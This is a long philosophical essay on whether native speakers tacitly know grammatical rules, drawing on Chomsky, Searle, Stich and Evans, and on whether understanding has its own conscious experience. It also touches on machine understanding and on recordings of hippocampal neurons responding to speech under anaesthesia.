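The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives other examples. "Who did John and kiss Mary?" is not English, though the speaker clearly wants to know who kissed Mary along with John. The philosopher Georges Rey calls such strings "WhyNots". People almost never say them, so parents have no occasion to correct them, and schools don't teach children to avoid them. In "Instinctively, birds who fly swim", "instinctively" modifies "swim", although "fly" is nearer and birds do fly by instinct. Speakers interpret the sentence correctly by following its structure and ignoring what they know about birds.

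### Knowing a rule and fitting one

English speakers may know the rule about "them" unconsciously and be guided by it when they judge sentences. Or the rule may only describe their judgements, as an equation describes the path of a thrown ball. In *Objections to Chomsky* (London Review of Books, 1981), the philosopher Michael Dummett wrote that the claim of Chomsky's that mattered to philosophy was that mastery of a language is unconscious knowledge. He thought Chomsky's claim about inborn limits on which languages children can learn was empirical and had no great philosophical consequences.

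Listening to what people say may not decide between the two possibilities. The invented language had a rule that built each sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase. We could do without verb phrases and use these rules:

1. Sentence → NounPhrase + Verb + NounPhrase
2. NounPhrase → the + Noun, *or* the + Adjective + Noun
3. NounPhrase → NounPhrase + that + Verb + NounPhrase

These rules generate exactly the same sentences as the original four. If a native speaker can't state either set, it isn't obvious what it would mean to say that they know one and not the other. W. V. Quine, a philosopher at Harvard, made this kind of objection to Chomsky around 1970. He distinguished behaviour that merely fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides, and he thought a rule guides speakers only if they can state it.

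Chomsky answers that scientists often have several theories that fit the same observations, and they look for more evidence. In his 2007 reply to Boden, he says that speakers' judgements don't exhaust the evidence, which could also come from language acquisition, aphasia or neuroscience. In one well-known experiment, people who heard a click in the middle of a recorded sentence tended to report it as closer to a phrase boundary than it was. This suggests that phrases matter to how people process speech, which would help to choose between two grammars that divide sentences differently. But in a passage that *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)* quotes, Chomsky says that we learn more from the experiment about whether clicks are a good test than about phrases, because the other evidence for phrases is much stronger.

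### What Searle thought was missing in 1972

Searle criticised Chomsky in The New York Review of Books eight years before publishing the Chinese room argument. He compared Chomsky's achievement to that of Keynes or Freud, but complained that nobody had explained in what sense speakers "know" the rules. Chomsky didn't claim that people run through a derivation, even unconsciously, whenever they speak.

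Most of Searle's criticism was about meaning. Chomsky's 1965 theory included a component that produced a "reading" for each meaning of a sentence. "I went to the bank" would get two readings, but "I went to the bank and deposited some money in my account" only one. Searle argued that if a reading was an English paraphrase, it explained nothing, since understanding a paraphrase requires the same ability that the theory was meant to explain. If it was only a list of elements, nothing made it a meaning. He pointed out that piles of stones would satisfy all the formal requirements, with three piles for a sentence with three meanings and none for a sentence that made no sense, but the theory would then relate sounds to stones rather than to meanings.

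Chomsky's colleagues hoped to discover a universal alphabet of meanings in which to write the readings. Searle replied that this would be either another language, which somebody would have to understand, or another list. Harnad's dictionary, which defines Chinese words in Chinese, has much the same problem.

Searle thought the missing ingredient was what people do with sentences, such as stating, asking, promising and warning, which philosophers call speech acts. On his account, someone who knows what "The flower is red" means knows that a speaker who says it seriously is committed to the flower's being red. He thought studying language without considering communication was as perverse as studying the heart without considering that it pumps blood. He allowed that grammar can be studied separately, just as one could study the rules of baseball without mentioning that people play it.

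Chomsky had written that meaning "need not involve communication or even the attempt to communicate". People do think in words when nobody is listening, but Searle counted this as communicating with oneself, which protects his claim but also weakens it.

If Searle was right about meaning, speakers may still know the rule about "them", but they must know other things as well. Few people would dispute that they need this other knowledge. When Searle criticised a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker for relying on words and rules alone, Pinker replied in The New York Review of Books (2002) that he considered them necessary for understanding but not sufficient. For example, he wrote, a reader can't fully understand "Bush Defeats Gore" without knowing what an electoral defeat is.

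### The connection principle

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, attacked the unconscious rules directly. He argued that a state can be mental only if it could, at least in principle, become conscious, and called this the connection principle. The argument has six steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A thirsty person really wants water, whereas a dry lawn only behaves as if it did. Only the person's state is really about water, and only states like that are mental.
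2. Every such state represents its object in some particular way, which Searle calls its "aspectual shape". A person who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H<sub>2</sub>O, although they are the same stuff.
3. Facts about behaviour or nerve cells can't fully determine the aspectual shape. For example, anyone who walks to the tap for water is also walking to it for H<sub>2</sub>O.
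4. While a state is unconscious, the only facts about it are facts about nerve cells.
5. An unconscious state can therefore have an aspectual shape only because it is the kind of state that could become a conscious thought.
6. So an unconscious mental state is a feature of the brain that is capable of causing conscious thoughts.

This allows for ordinary unconscious beliefs. People who are asleep still believe that Paris is in France, because they could bring it to mind when awake. Searle calls such states "shallowly unconscious", as Paul Churchland explains in a review for the London Review of Books. But prompting doesn't bring the rule about "them" to mind, so on Searle's view the rule isn't in the mind at all, and speakers only behave as if they were following it.

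Searle wanted cognitive science to change its explanations as biology did after Darwin. People once said that plants turn their leaves towards the sun because they want to survive. Biologists now say that hormones turn the leaves, and that plants whose leaves turned this way left more offspring. Similarly, Searle thought that nerve cells cause the pattern in people's judgements about the word "them". He thought that the pattern may be useful to speakers, but that the rule itself causes nothing.

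He accepted that children have an inborn device for acquiring language and that it limits which languages they can acquire. He only denied that it helps to add that the device unconsciously follows rules of universal grammar. Human eyes can't see infrared light, but nobody thinks this is because the visual system follows a rule against seeing it.

Chomsky's definition of universal grammar is broad enough to cover such a device. He and Searle disagree about whether a description in terms of rules adds anything to a description in terms of nerve cells. At present it clearly does, since we can use the rule about "them" to make predictions about sentences nobody has ever said, and no neuroscientist could derive those predictions from a brain. Searle could accept this. He says theories of this sort are sometimes better understood as speculative neurophysiology, meaning guesses about what nerve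 cells do.

### Trouble with "in principle"

Step 3 has to exclude every other account of aspectual shape. Fodor and Lepore say in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle's whole argument is that he can't think of anything else that would separate real intentionality from the imitation kind. One alternative is an inferential theory, on which wanting water and wanting H<sub>2</sub>O differ because they have different roles in reasoning. Only somebody who thinks of the liquid as H<sub>2</sub>O will conclude that it contains hydrogen. A state could have such a role without ever being conscious.

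The meaning of "in principle" is also unclear. Searle describes people whose desire for water is blocked from becoming conscious. He counts the desire as mental because the same brain state produces a conscious desire in other people. He treats patients with blindsight similarly.

Ned Block used this reasoning against Searle in a commentary published with Searle's article. In some English dialects the "ng" of "finger" has a hard *g* and the "ng" of "singer" doesn't. If we tell speakers of such a dialect that "to bling" means to look under tables and ask what they would call a person who blings, they say "blinger", to rhyme with "singer". They have never heard the word before, so they can't be relying on a memorised list. Block then imagines people who have the same brain state when they apply this pronunciation rule but are conscious of applying it. By Searle's reasoning, ordinary speakers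 also have a blockage, and the rule is accessible to consciousness in principle. The same argument applies to any unconscious rule, so the connection principle no longer rules anything out.

Searle could argue that a blockage departs from normal human functioning, whereas no normal human is conscious of the rules of grammar. But it is hard to see why normal human functioning should determine whether a state is about anything.

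Block also asked which kind of consciousness Searle meant. If he meant access consciousness, it would be strange to call one state mental and another not when the two are otherwise exactly alike and only the first is in a position to affect reasoning and speech. If he meant phenomenal consciousness, he would have to show that there is nothing it is like for the language system to apply a rule. Asking people wouldn't help, because the parts of the mind that answer questions have no information about whether there is.

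Searle replied that "conscious" has no access sense. He used the word to mean experience, which he thought was either present or absent, though it could vary in intensity. He said that a driver on "automatic pilot" must still be faintly conscious of the road, or the car would crash. Few people will believe that some part of them has hidden experiences of pronoun rules, but Block is right that it is hard to prove they don't.

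### Grammar as a natural object

Chomsky's commentary, *Accessibility "in principle"* (1990), was published with Searle's article. In his response, Searle complained that Chomsky took him to believe in an "inner eye" that gives people special knowledge of their own minds. Searle said that he had made no use of introspection, didn't believe in it, and thought people knew their own conscious states rather poorly. His principle was about what mental states are, not how we find out about them.

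Chomsky cited a 1988 study by John Marshall and Peter Halligan of a woman who, after brain damage, ignored the left side of what she saw. They showed her two drawings of a house, identical except for flames coming out of the left side of one. She said the drawings were the same, but when they asked which house she would rather live in, she usually chose the one that wasn't on fire. Information she couldn't report was apparently influencing her choice. Searle can explain this by saying that brain damage blocked her awareness of the flames, which are the sort of thing people can be conscious of. The rules of grammar are a better test of his view, because nobody is ever conscious of them in the way people can be conscious of flames.

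Chomsky's more general reply is that scientists need not limit their study to what people are conscious of. In a lecture on chomsky.info (2011), he called the demand that rules be accessible to introspection "a dogma that's largely incoherent". In an interview on the same site, he compares language to a bodily organ, one of many interacting systems that scientists have to separate from the others, with some idealisation, before they can study it. In *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind*, he treats the study of language as part of psychology or, more broadly, human biology.

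The comparison with an organ supports the claim that grammar is real, but it doesn't obviously support the claim that speakers *know* it. The liver carries out complicated chemistry, but nobody thinks the liver or its owner therefore knows any chemistry. If grammar is like that, Searle seems right that the rules only describe it.

Chomsky doesn't think much depends on the word "know", and has said that anyone who dislikes it can say that speakers "cognize" their grammar instead. In *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, he treats the ordinary concept of a language similarly, as good enough for everyday life but something every serious approach to language has to depart from. He still has a reason to stay close to "know", which is that the grammar leads speakers to judge things they clearly do know, such as that "them" doesn't refer to the men, while the liver's chemistry doesn't lead its owner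 to any judgements about chemistry.

Searle's 2002 review of *New Horizons* started another dispute. He argued that Chomsky had abandoned his original project, which was to list the rules of each language. Chomsky later came to think that there are no rules for forming relative clauses in Hindi or passives in Japanese, only principles that apply to all languages and settings that differ between them. Sylvain Bromberger, a philosopher at MIT, replied in The New York Review of Books that the core conjectures had survived. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition still hold that each sentence has a derivation, that universal conditions govern every step, and that the inborn nature of the mind fixes those conditions. Bromberger preferred to call the steps "mappings" because he thought "rule" had too many irrelevant connotations. Searle insisted that Chomsky had meant "rule" in the familiar sense in which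 people follow rules, and had claimed that rules guide speakers and don't merely describe them.

Searle seems right that this was a real change. But the change matters less for the example of "them", because the restriction on pronouns applies across many constructions and is one of the general principles that Chomsky kept. Speakers can't bring this restriction to mind whether we call it a rule, a principle or a mapping. Perhaps "mapping" is the better word, since we don't expect people to state their mappings.

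### Stich and Evans

Stephen Stich, an American philosopher, proposed a compromise in 1978. He thought that some states inside people store information and help produce their beliefs without being beliefs themselves. He called these states "subdoxastic", from the Greek word for belief. They differ from beliefs in that people normally can't become conscious of them and they don't combine freely with a person's beliefs to produce new conclusions.

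His example was a rule of grammar. Suppose the rule is stored in your language system, and you believe that if it is part of your language, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also *believed* that the rule was part of your language, you would conclude that Chomsky was mistaken, but having it stored doesn't lead you to this conclusion. The stored information affects your judgements about sentences and little else.

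Stich's account fits the facts about native speakers well. Speakers can use the judgement that "them" isn't the men in any way they like, for example to work out whom the men were looking for, but they can't use the rule behind it like this. But we can ask, as Block asked Searle, whether the judgement and the rule are different kinds of state or differ only in how they are connected to the rest of the mind.

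In 1981 the British philosopher Gareth Evans gave a more precise account of what tacit knowledge might be. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred possible sentences. Someone who understands all of them might have learned a hundred facts, one for each sentence, or they might have learned twenty word meanings and one way of combining a name with a predicate. Either way, they would understand the same sentences.

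Evans argued that they would still differ. If somebody tacitly knows what the name "John" means, then a single state explains why they understand all ten sentences containing it. We could look for that state in two ways:

- **Learning.** Somebody who picks up a new name from a few sentences should then understand it in combination with all the predicates they already know.
- **Loss.** Brain damage that destroys the state should remove all ten sentences together, whereas a hundred separate abilities could disappear one at a time.

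This largely answers Quine. Two theories that give the same results for every sentence may differ about what is inside the speaker, and there can be evidence about that even if the speaker can't state either theory. Evans's method, which he illustrated with word meanings, also works for grammar. TST, the Italian patient who corrected agreement errors, did so at similar rates in all three kinds of sentence with an article, a noun and an adjective. We would expect this if one impaired mechanism handled all three, though separate mechanisms might also happen to produce similar rates.

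Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief, because a belief can serve many different projects. Someone who believes a substance is poisonous can avoid it, give it to an enemy, or take tiny doses to build up immunity. A rat that has learned to avoid a food that made it ill can only avoid it. Speakers' knowledge of the rule about "them" is more like the rat's state, because they can use it only for speaking and understanding.

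This seems a better account of native speakers than Searle's or Chomsky's, because it explains how a rule could guide people who can't state it without assuming they have hidden beliefs about linguistics. But it sets a fairly low bar for tacit knowledge. A pocket calculator probably has a single mechanism that explains many of its sums, so on this account it may tacitly know something about addition.

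### Could a machine know a grammar?

McGinn suggests in passing that a computer may only simulate knowing grammar. If so, it would lack both knowledge of grammar and whatever else understanding requires.

Searle would agree that the machine only simulates knowledge. In his reply to Pinker in The New York Review of Books, he distinguishes a person who consciously works out their income tax from a computer that processes information only relative to the people who use it. In this weaker sense, he says, a tree processes information about the seasons and prints it out as rings. But on his connection principle, native speakers don't know the rule about "them" either. Of the three, only the man in the Chinese room, who reads his instructions in English and consciously follows them, is really following rules. So the principle doesn't support McGinn's contrast between people who know their grammar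 and machines that only simulate it, and he would need some other reason for it.

On Evans's account, whether a machine has tacit knowledge of grammar depends on what is inside it. Block's machine, which looks up each conversation in an enormous list, has no such knowledge, because each entry is separate from all the others. A program that produces torvel sentences by applying the rules probably has it, since a single stored rule affects every sentence containing a noun phrase. If nobody programmed a machine with rules, we would have to find out whether it had developed something similar. This is easier to test in machines than in people, because researchers can disable parts of a machine and see which sentences it gets wrong.

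On Stich's account, people's subdoxastic states feed into beliefs, such as the belief that "them" doesn't refer to the men. If a machine has no beliefs, its stored rules don't feed into any. We could still say that it has the rules, but it would lack the part of the process that makes us want to talk about knowledge.

Chomsky thinks that asking whether machines think is like asking whether submarines swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. He argues that this is a decision about whether to extend a word, not a discovery about aeroplanes or submarines. Fooling people into mistaking a submarine for a whale wouldn't show that submarines swim, and it wouldn't show that they don't. He points out that Turing, whose test people often use to argue about thinking machines, had himself called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion".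 (Chomsky's criticism of language models is a separate matter, and concerns what they can tell us about human language.)

We already know everything relevant about how submarines move, but we may not know all the relevant facts about thinking and understanding, so the comparison is weaker there. Whether a machine has any experience, for example, is presumably a fact about the machine, whatever we decide to call it. Chomsky's view is more convincing for grammar. If researchers found exactly which internal states make a machine treat "them" differently in the two sentences about the men, and whether the same states do this for other sentences, there would be little left to discover by asking whether it really *knows* the rule.

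## Two listeners and one broadcast: what it is like to understand

Native speakers can't bring the rules of their grammar to mind, but they can usually tell whether they understand what somebody is saying. Perhaps they can tell because understanding feels like something. Galen Strawson supported this idea in *Mental Reality* (1994) with an example in which Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, hear the same news broadcast in French. Even if their ears are equally good, it is hard to believe that listening is the same experience for both. Strawson concluded that Jacques has an "understanding experience" that Jack lacks.

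Smithies (2013), in *The Nature of Cognitive Phenomenology*, points out that almost everybody in this debate agrees that some experience goes with understanding. They disagree about what that experience consists of. Some think it is entirely sensory, in a broad sense that covers mental images, silent speech and the bodily feelings of emotions. Strawson and his allies think something would be left if we took all of these away.

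### Sounds, pictures and feelings

Jesse Prinz, a philosopher who holds the sensory view, set it out in the National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010), an online discussion in which Strawson also took part. Prinz describes several things that happen when people understand a sentence:

- They form images. People who learn that *ng'ombe* is Swahili for "cow" will probably picture a cow.
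- They group and stress the sounds differently. Somebody who learns that *habari gani* is a question will repeat it with a rising pitch.
- Replies come to mind. "How are things going?" brings answers with it, but *habari gani* doesn't if you know no Swahili.
- They have feelings about what they hear. "I'm very hot" may annoy a listener who takes it for vanity, or send a more charitable one to the air conditioner.

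Much of the difference between Jack and Jacques comes from how they group the sounds. Foreign speech sounds like an unbroken stream, while speakers of the language hear separate words. Listeners can even hear single sounds differently. "Raw" and "law" sound different to English speakers but the same to Japanese speakers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* therefore treats the difference between the two men as at least partly auditory. The same vibrations reach both of them, but they have different experiences of sound, so the case can't show that Jacques has anything more than richer hearing, along with some images and feelings.

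Strawson thinks this leaves out what makes conversation interesting. He points out that three small sounds can make somebody faint. Prinz can answer that the listener's brain works out the meaning unconsciously and that the shock follows. But suppose you find three thoughts on unrelated subjects equally interesting. According to Strawson, Prinz has to say that you have the same feeling of interest each time, so the experience of thinking them differs only in the sound of the words, if you hear any. Strawson finds this obviously false, while Prinz admits that it seems obviously true to him.

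David Pitt's 2004 argument relies less on what seems obvious. We can often tell which thought we are having without working it out. Pitt holds that we could not do this unless each thought had its own distinctive experience. Prinz says that we know what we are thinking because we hear the words in our heads. Pitt replies that people can hear words without knowing what they mean, whereas they know what their own thoughts mean. Prinz calls this an illusion. When we are fluent, related words and images come so easily that we mistake awareness of a word for awareness of its meaning. Peter Carruthers, another philosopher, thinks that we find out what we are thinking by interpreting our silent speech, quickly and without noticing.

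### One sentence with two meanings

An ambiguous sentence is a better test than the broadcast, because one person can hear the same recording twice. But the sentence should be one whose grouping and stress can stay the same under both meanings. The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson used "Visiting relatives can be boring", which may be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to see you. The two meanings group the words differently, so Prinz can say that the sentence acquires a different melody in the listener's head. Horgan and Tienson's other example, "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", means that dogs whom other dogs follow also follow dogs, and it acquires a rhythm as soon as the listener understands it. "This curry is hot" avoids the problem, because it can sound the same whether the speaker means chilli or temperature.

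Charles Siewert's own example is "I hope the food's not too hot for you", where "hot" can mean spicy or high in temperature. Siewert, Strawson and Pitt would say that the listener experiences the meaning, and that this meaning changes between the two readings. Prinz would look for a sensory change, such as imagining a burning tongue in one case and steam in the other. He discusses a similar sentence, "The rat entered the factory", which may be about a rodent or a strikebreaker. He agrees that the two readings feel different, but attributes this to different images and the different trains of thought that follow.

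Smithies doubts that such images always occur, and people can understand remarks about curry without picturing it. The sensory view has more trouble with abstract sentences. "The result was significant" may mean that the result was important or only that it passed a statistical test, and neither meaning is easy to picture. Prinz admits that very abstract thoughts are his hardest cases. He says his own experience of working on a mathematical problem is just a series of words and emotions.

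Carruthers has a different explanation, which doesn't need an image every time. He used to accept that concepts shape experience from within, but his former student Bénédicte Veillet changed his mind, and they wrote against the idea together. He now holds that we hear meaning as well as sound, but that the meaning is conscious only in Block's access sense. When you hear "This curry is hot", the information that the sentence is about chilli comes attached to the sound, ready for use in reasoning. It may affect your experience, for instance by changing what you attend to, but it isn't part of the experience.

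This is probably the best reply on the sensory side, since it explains why so many people insist that something changes when they switch between meanings. Something does change, and they know it. But the listener is awake and aware that the sentence is now about chilli, and Strawson could fairly ask why that awareness doesn't count as experience.

Michael Tye and Briggs Wright argue that thoughts can't belong to the stream of experience because they don't unfold in time as experiences do. The sound of "This curry is hot" has a first half and a second half, but nobody is halfway through the thought after "This curry". Siewert replies in *On needing time to think* that the reasons for accepting some of their premises undermine others, and that thought occurs in time in a way they overlook. The ambiguity of "hot" seems to help Siewert a little, because a listener switches from the chilli meaning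 to the temperature meaning at a particular moment. But Tye and Wright could accept this and say that only the sensory effects of the switch take time.

Perhaps people differ. When the psychologists Russell Hurlburt and Sarah Akhter asked people to report their inner experience, many described thinking something definite without any words or images. Carruthers suspects that such reports are unreliable, because people often make up explanations of their own behaviour without realising it. That is a reason to be cautious about these reports, and equally about Prinz's report that he finds only words and feelings.

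So it seems likely that experience changes with the meaning of a sentence, at least for many people. The examples don't show whether the change is part of understanding the sentence or a result of understanding it. If it is a result, as Prinz thinks, a listener could in principle understand the sentence without the change in experience.

### Wittgenstein's pupil

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued long before this debate that no experience amounts to understanding. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he describes somebody who watches another person write the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says "Now I can go on!" The watcher may have tried out formulas until *n*² + *n* − 1 fitted, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8, 10. He may have had no clear thought, only the feeling "That's easy!", or he may have continued the series without any particular feeling.

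Wittgenstein argues that none of these is the understanding itself, because each could happen to somebody who doesn't understand. The formula could come to mind without the watcher knowing how to use it. He could also have the same feeling of certainty as a person who got it right, and then write 40 when the next number is 41. Similarly, if Jacques hears that there are no trains today, feels that he has understood, and sets off for the station to catch one, we would doubt that he understood.

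This is a good argument against the idea that understanding is a general "Aha!" feeling, though Strawson's side doesn't usually hold that idea. Smithies notes that the experience seems to vary with what the listener understands, as in the two readings of the curry sentence, so it can't be one feeling for every sentence. But the formula in Wittgenstein's example is already very specific, and having it in mind isn't enough for understanding. It is hard to see how a more specific experience would help, since a person could have it and still go wrong.

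Someone might reply that the watcher understood for a moment and then lost that understanding. Wittgenstein considers this and says that whether we would describe a case that way depends on the circumstances. We do talk like this, which suggests that what people can do matters more than what passed through their minds.

He didn't deny that words can have a feel. He noted that a word repeated ten times can become a mere sound, and he imagined a "meaning-blind" person who never has such experiences. He seems to have thought that this person wouldn't lose much. If they heard "This curry is hot", they might blow on it or reach for the yoghurt, depending on the context, as anybody else would.

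### How big is the Sun?

David Bourget, one of the two philosophers who ran the PhilPapers survey, gives consciousness a much larger role. *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (Bourget 2015) starts from the difference between believing something and grasping it. One of his examples is Jane, who has smoked for fifteen years and knows all about the risks. When a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer, Jane quits smoking for good. Bourget says she has learned nothing new about how dangerous smoking is, but she now grasps it.

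In another example, Bourget learned at school that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth. He believed it, but he grasped it better when he heard the two compared to a basketball and an apple seed. Similarly, people who have never seen colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red and know a great deal of physics, but on Bourget's view they don't really grasp what they believe. Knut Nordby, a scientist who saw no colours at all, said much the same about himself.

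On an inferential theory, grasping a thought means being able to draw the right conclusions from it. The simplest way to make this exact would be:

grasp of a thought = the consequences a person can infer ÷ all its consequences

If we measured a person's grasp of a thought by the share of its consequences they can draw, everybody's grasp of everything would be zero, because every thought has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many. If we counted the consequences a perfect reasoner would draw instead, everybody would grasp everything perfectly. Bourget adds that you can grasp the shape of a page by looking at it, even if you are very bad at geometry. He concludes that to grasp a thought is to have an experience with that thought as its content. He says this experience can't be present when the grasp is missing, whereas a feeling that one understands can be.

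The arithmetic is a weaker objection to the inferential account than it seems. An inferential theorist could say that people grasp a thought well enough if they can draw the conclusions that matter for their purposes, without specifying an exact percentage. We don't expect one from any other account of understanding.

The comparison with the basketball is also less helpful than Bourget suggests. A ball with 1/1,300,000 of the volume of a basketball would be about two millimetres across, and an apple seed has several times that volume. People who picture the basketball and the seed therefore get a vivid impression of the wrong ratio, and they can't tell from the picture that it is wrong. Bourget accepts that in such cases we grasp only something similar but vaguer. But this is close to Wittgenstein's point, because the experience makes us feel that we have grasped the fact, and we need the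 number, which we can't picture, to check whether we have.

Bourget's examples also concern more than understanding a sentence. Jane knew what "Smoking is bad for you" meant before her colleague fell ill. Bourget says that a colour-blind person who asks for a red shirt really does want a red one. So his theory, even if it is right, allows somebody to know what is said without having the matching experience. They lack something beyond that knowledge, which may be why pictures of one hungry family raise more money than statistics about millions.

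### Where thoughts get their subject matter

If Bourget is right, experience improves our hold on thoughts that we could have without it. Horgan and Tienson argued in 2002 for something stronger, that a thought is about anything at all only because of experience. Philosophers call this phenomenal intentionality. On this view conscious states are about things by their nature, and everything else, including the beliefs of somebody who is asleep, borrows its subject matter from them. (Searle's connection principle is a relative of this view.)

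Smithies gives what is perhaps the simplest argument for it:

1. Suppose that you are having an experience of a white cup on a black table.
2. Imagine a being whose experience is exactly like yours, whatever else is true of it.
3. That being also seems to see a white cup on a black table.
4. So sharing your experience is enough for sharing at least some of what your mental states are about.

This is plausible for cups. Horgan and Tienson need it to hold for thoughts too, so that anybody with exactly your experience while you think that 17 is a prime number would also be thinking that. Prinz would deny this, because that person might share only the silent words "17 is prime", just as Jack could silently repeat a French sentence without knowing what it meant. The argument therefore works for thoughts only if there is an experience of meaning, or if ordinary perception can include meanings.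 Smithies leaves open whether perception can include them, because we already hear speech as divided into kinds of sound that don't directly match its physical properties, and we might hear meanings in the same way.

Putnam's imagined planet, where a different liquid fills the rivers, raises another difficulty. A girl there and a girl here might have exactly the same experiences and still talk about different liquids. Most defenders of phenomenal intentionality accept this and say there are two kinds of aboutness, only one of which comes from experience. But then the argument no longer shows that a being without experience couldn't think about anything, since it might still have the other kind through its causal connections with the world.

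### Jacques without any experience

Suppose that Jacques has a double who acts exactly as he does and processes the same information, but has no experience. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. The double hears that there are no trains, swears in French and phones his office. If somebody asks him what he understood, he explains it correctly. He would also insist that understanding French feels like something. The man in the Chinese room stays where he is after reading that the door is unlocked, but what the double hears affects everything he says and does. In Block's terms, the double has access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness.

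Many philosophers doubt that such a being is possible, but asking what he understands helps to separate the views. Not all the philosophers in the table wrote about a case like this, so some of the answers are only what their views imply.

| View | What the double has | Does he understand the news? |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | Abilities, but nothing mental | No |
| Horgan and Tienson | Correct speech that is not about anything, or is so only in the causal sense | No, or only in a thin sense |
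| Bourget | Possibly beliefs, but no grasp of them | He may believe it but doesn't grasp it |
| Prinz, Carruthers | The unconscious processing, without the images and feelings | Probably yes |
| Wittgenstein | The ability to go on correctly | We would have no reason to deny it |

In *Mental Reality*, Strawson considers simpler cases, starting with a machine that sorts circles from squares by letting them fall through round and square holes. We wouldn't call its ability mental. He then imagines a living creature that sorts shapes by sight but has no experience, and he thinks there may be no right answer about whether to call some of its abilities mental. He settles the matter by definition, so that only beings capable of experience have mental properties. He says that this is an intuition and that he isn't offering an argument for it. He therefore gives people who don't share the intuition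 no reason to deny that the double understands the news.

The comparison with the sorting machine doesn't give a reason either. The machine lacks experience, but it also lacks beliefs, memory and any use for the information that something is round. The double has all of these, or at least states with the same effects, and lacks only experience.

Uriah Kriegel, who defends Strawson's side, imagines a partial zombie called Zoe. She has no sensory experience, but there is still something it is like for her to see that a mathematical proof works. If Zoe is possible, there is an experience of understanding that isn't sensory. But Prinz will say that removing her sensory experience has already removed all her experience, so the example only persuades people who agree with Kriegel. Even if Zoe is possible, she wouldn't settle much about Jacques's double, since she would show that understanding can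 have an experience of its own, not that it must.

The conscious animals that McGinn mentions don't show whether understanding requires experience. A dog lying in front of Jacques's television presumably experiences the news without understanding it, as does Jack on the next chair, but that would show only that experience isn't enough for understanding. In a reply to a reader, McGinn also says that somebody could be a "semantic zombie", good at grammar but without any meanings. A semantic zombie differs from Jacques's double, unless meanings turn out to require experience.

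In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that thinking and understanding "mostly don't depend on consciousness". Where they do, he says, they depend on access consciousness, which current AI models can have. He doesn't claim that the models have experiences. He thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine the mind as a single package, in which every ability needs a conscious observer to run it. He points out that only living things used to lift objects, but nobody now minds saying that a forklift lifts a pallet.

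Whether the comparison works depends on what sort of word "understand" is. To lift something is to get it off the ground, however that feels. Tasting is probably different, since many of us would say that a machine that identifies wines correctly detects them but doesn't taste them. Strawson would group understanding with tasting, while Masley groups it with lifting. The example of Wittgenstein's pupil gives Masley some support, because when the pupil writes the wrong number we take back the claim that he understood, whatever he felt. We don't take back the claim that someone tasted a wine when they misidentify it.

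Nobody could settle the matter by finding a zombie, because a zombie would pass every test that Jacques passes. Researchers can play speech to temporarily unconscious people, but those people can't act on what they hear, for example by phoning the office about the trains.

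## Speech under anaesthesia and words shown too briefly to see

If Jacques were under a general anaesthetic, parts of his brain would still respond to the sound of the French news, though he would probably remember nothing afterwards. Researchers have used anaesthesia to find out how much of the processing involved in understanding speech a brain can do while the person is unconscious. They have also studied people who are asleep, and people who are awake but are shown words too briefly to see.

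### A podcast in the operating theatre

The most detailed recordings come from Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reported early results, and Nature published the finished study in 2026. The patients had epilepsy that drugs didn't control, and surgeons were about to remove the front part of one temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, a structure deep in the lobe that is important for memory. The surgeons first removed the outer tissue to expose the hippocampus. Then, with the patients' prior consent, they paused for half an hour and inserted a thin probe that recorded from hundreds of nerve cells at once. Afterwards they removed the hippocampus as planned.

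Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia* describes seven patients anaesthetised mainly with propofol. Some heard a series of tones. Four heard roughly seven-minute segments of a storytelling podcast, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Is the Unconscious Mind Aware of Its Surroundings*.

One tone in five had a different pitch from the rest. The cells responded differently to these odd tones, and the difference grew over about ten minutes. The effect was small. In the 2025 version, a program that used brain activity to tell odd tones from ordinary ones was right between 52% and 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For one of the two patients tested this way, the program did no better than chance when it used only the firing of the cells.

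### From a word to a firing rate

To find out whether a cell responds to what words mean, the researchers had to express meanings as numbers. Usually, a program processes a large amount of text and gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. In an invented example with only two numbers per word, "cat" might be (0.9, 0.1), "dog" (0.8, 0.2) and "pen" (0.1, 0.9). Real lists are much longer, and nobody decides what each number stands for, but some words are still closer together than others. In the embeddings that Katlowitz and colleagues used, "dog" was 1.8 units from "cat" and 2.5 from "pen".

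They then took the cells one at a time:

1. They measured how fast the cell fired in response to each word of the podcast.
2. They set aside a tenth of the words.
3. Using the other nine tenths, they looked for the weights that best turned a word's numbers into the cell's firing rate.
4. They used these weights to predict the cell's response to the words they had set aside, and compared the predictions with what the cell had done. They repeated this with a different tenth each time.

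In the invented example, the weights might give this formula:

firing rate = 1 + (2 × first number) + (1 × second number)

The cell should then fire 2.9 times a second for "cat", 2.8 times for "dog" and 2.1 times for "pen". If the researchers had set "dog" aside, they could still predict the cell's response to it, but only if the cell responds similarly to similar words.

For the 195 units in the 2025 version (a unit is a single cell, or a few that the probe couldn't separate), the average correlation between the predicted and actual firing rates was 0.46. Some of this correlation came from repeated words. People say "the" many times in a podcast, and a unit that always responded in the same way to the sound of "the" would appear to be responding to its meaning. When the researchers counted each word only once, the correlation fell to 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in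 a unit's firing. The predictions for most units were still better than chance.

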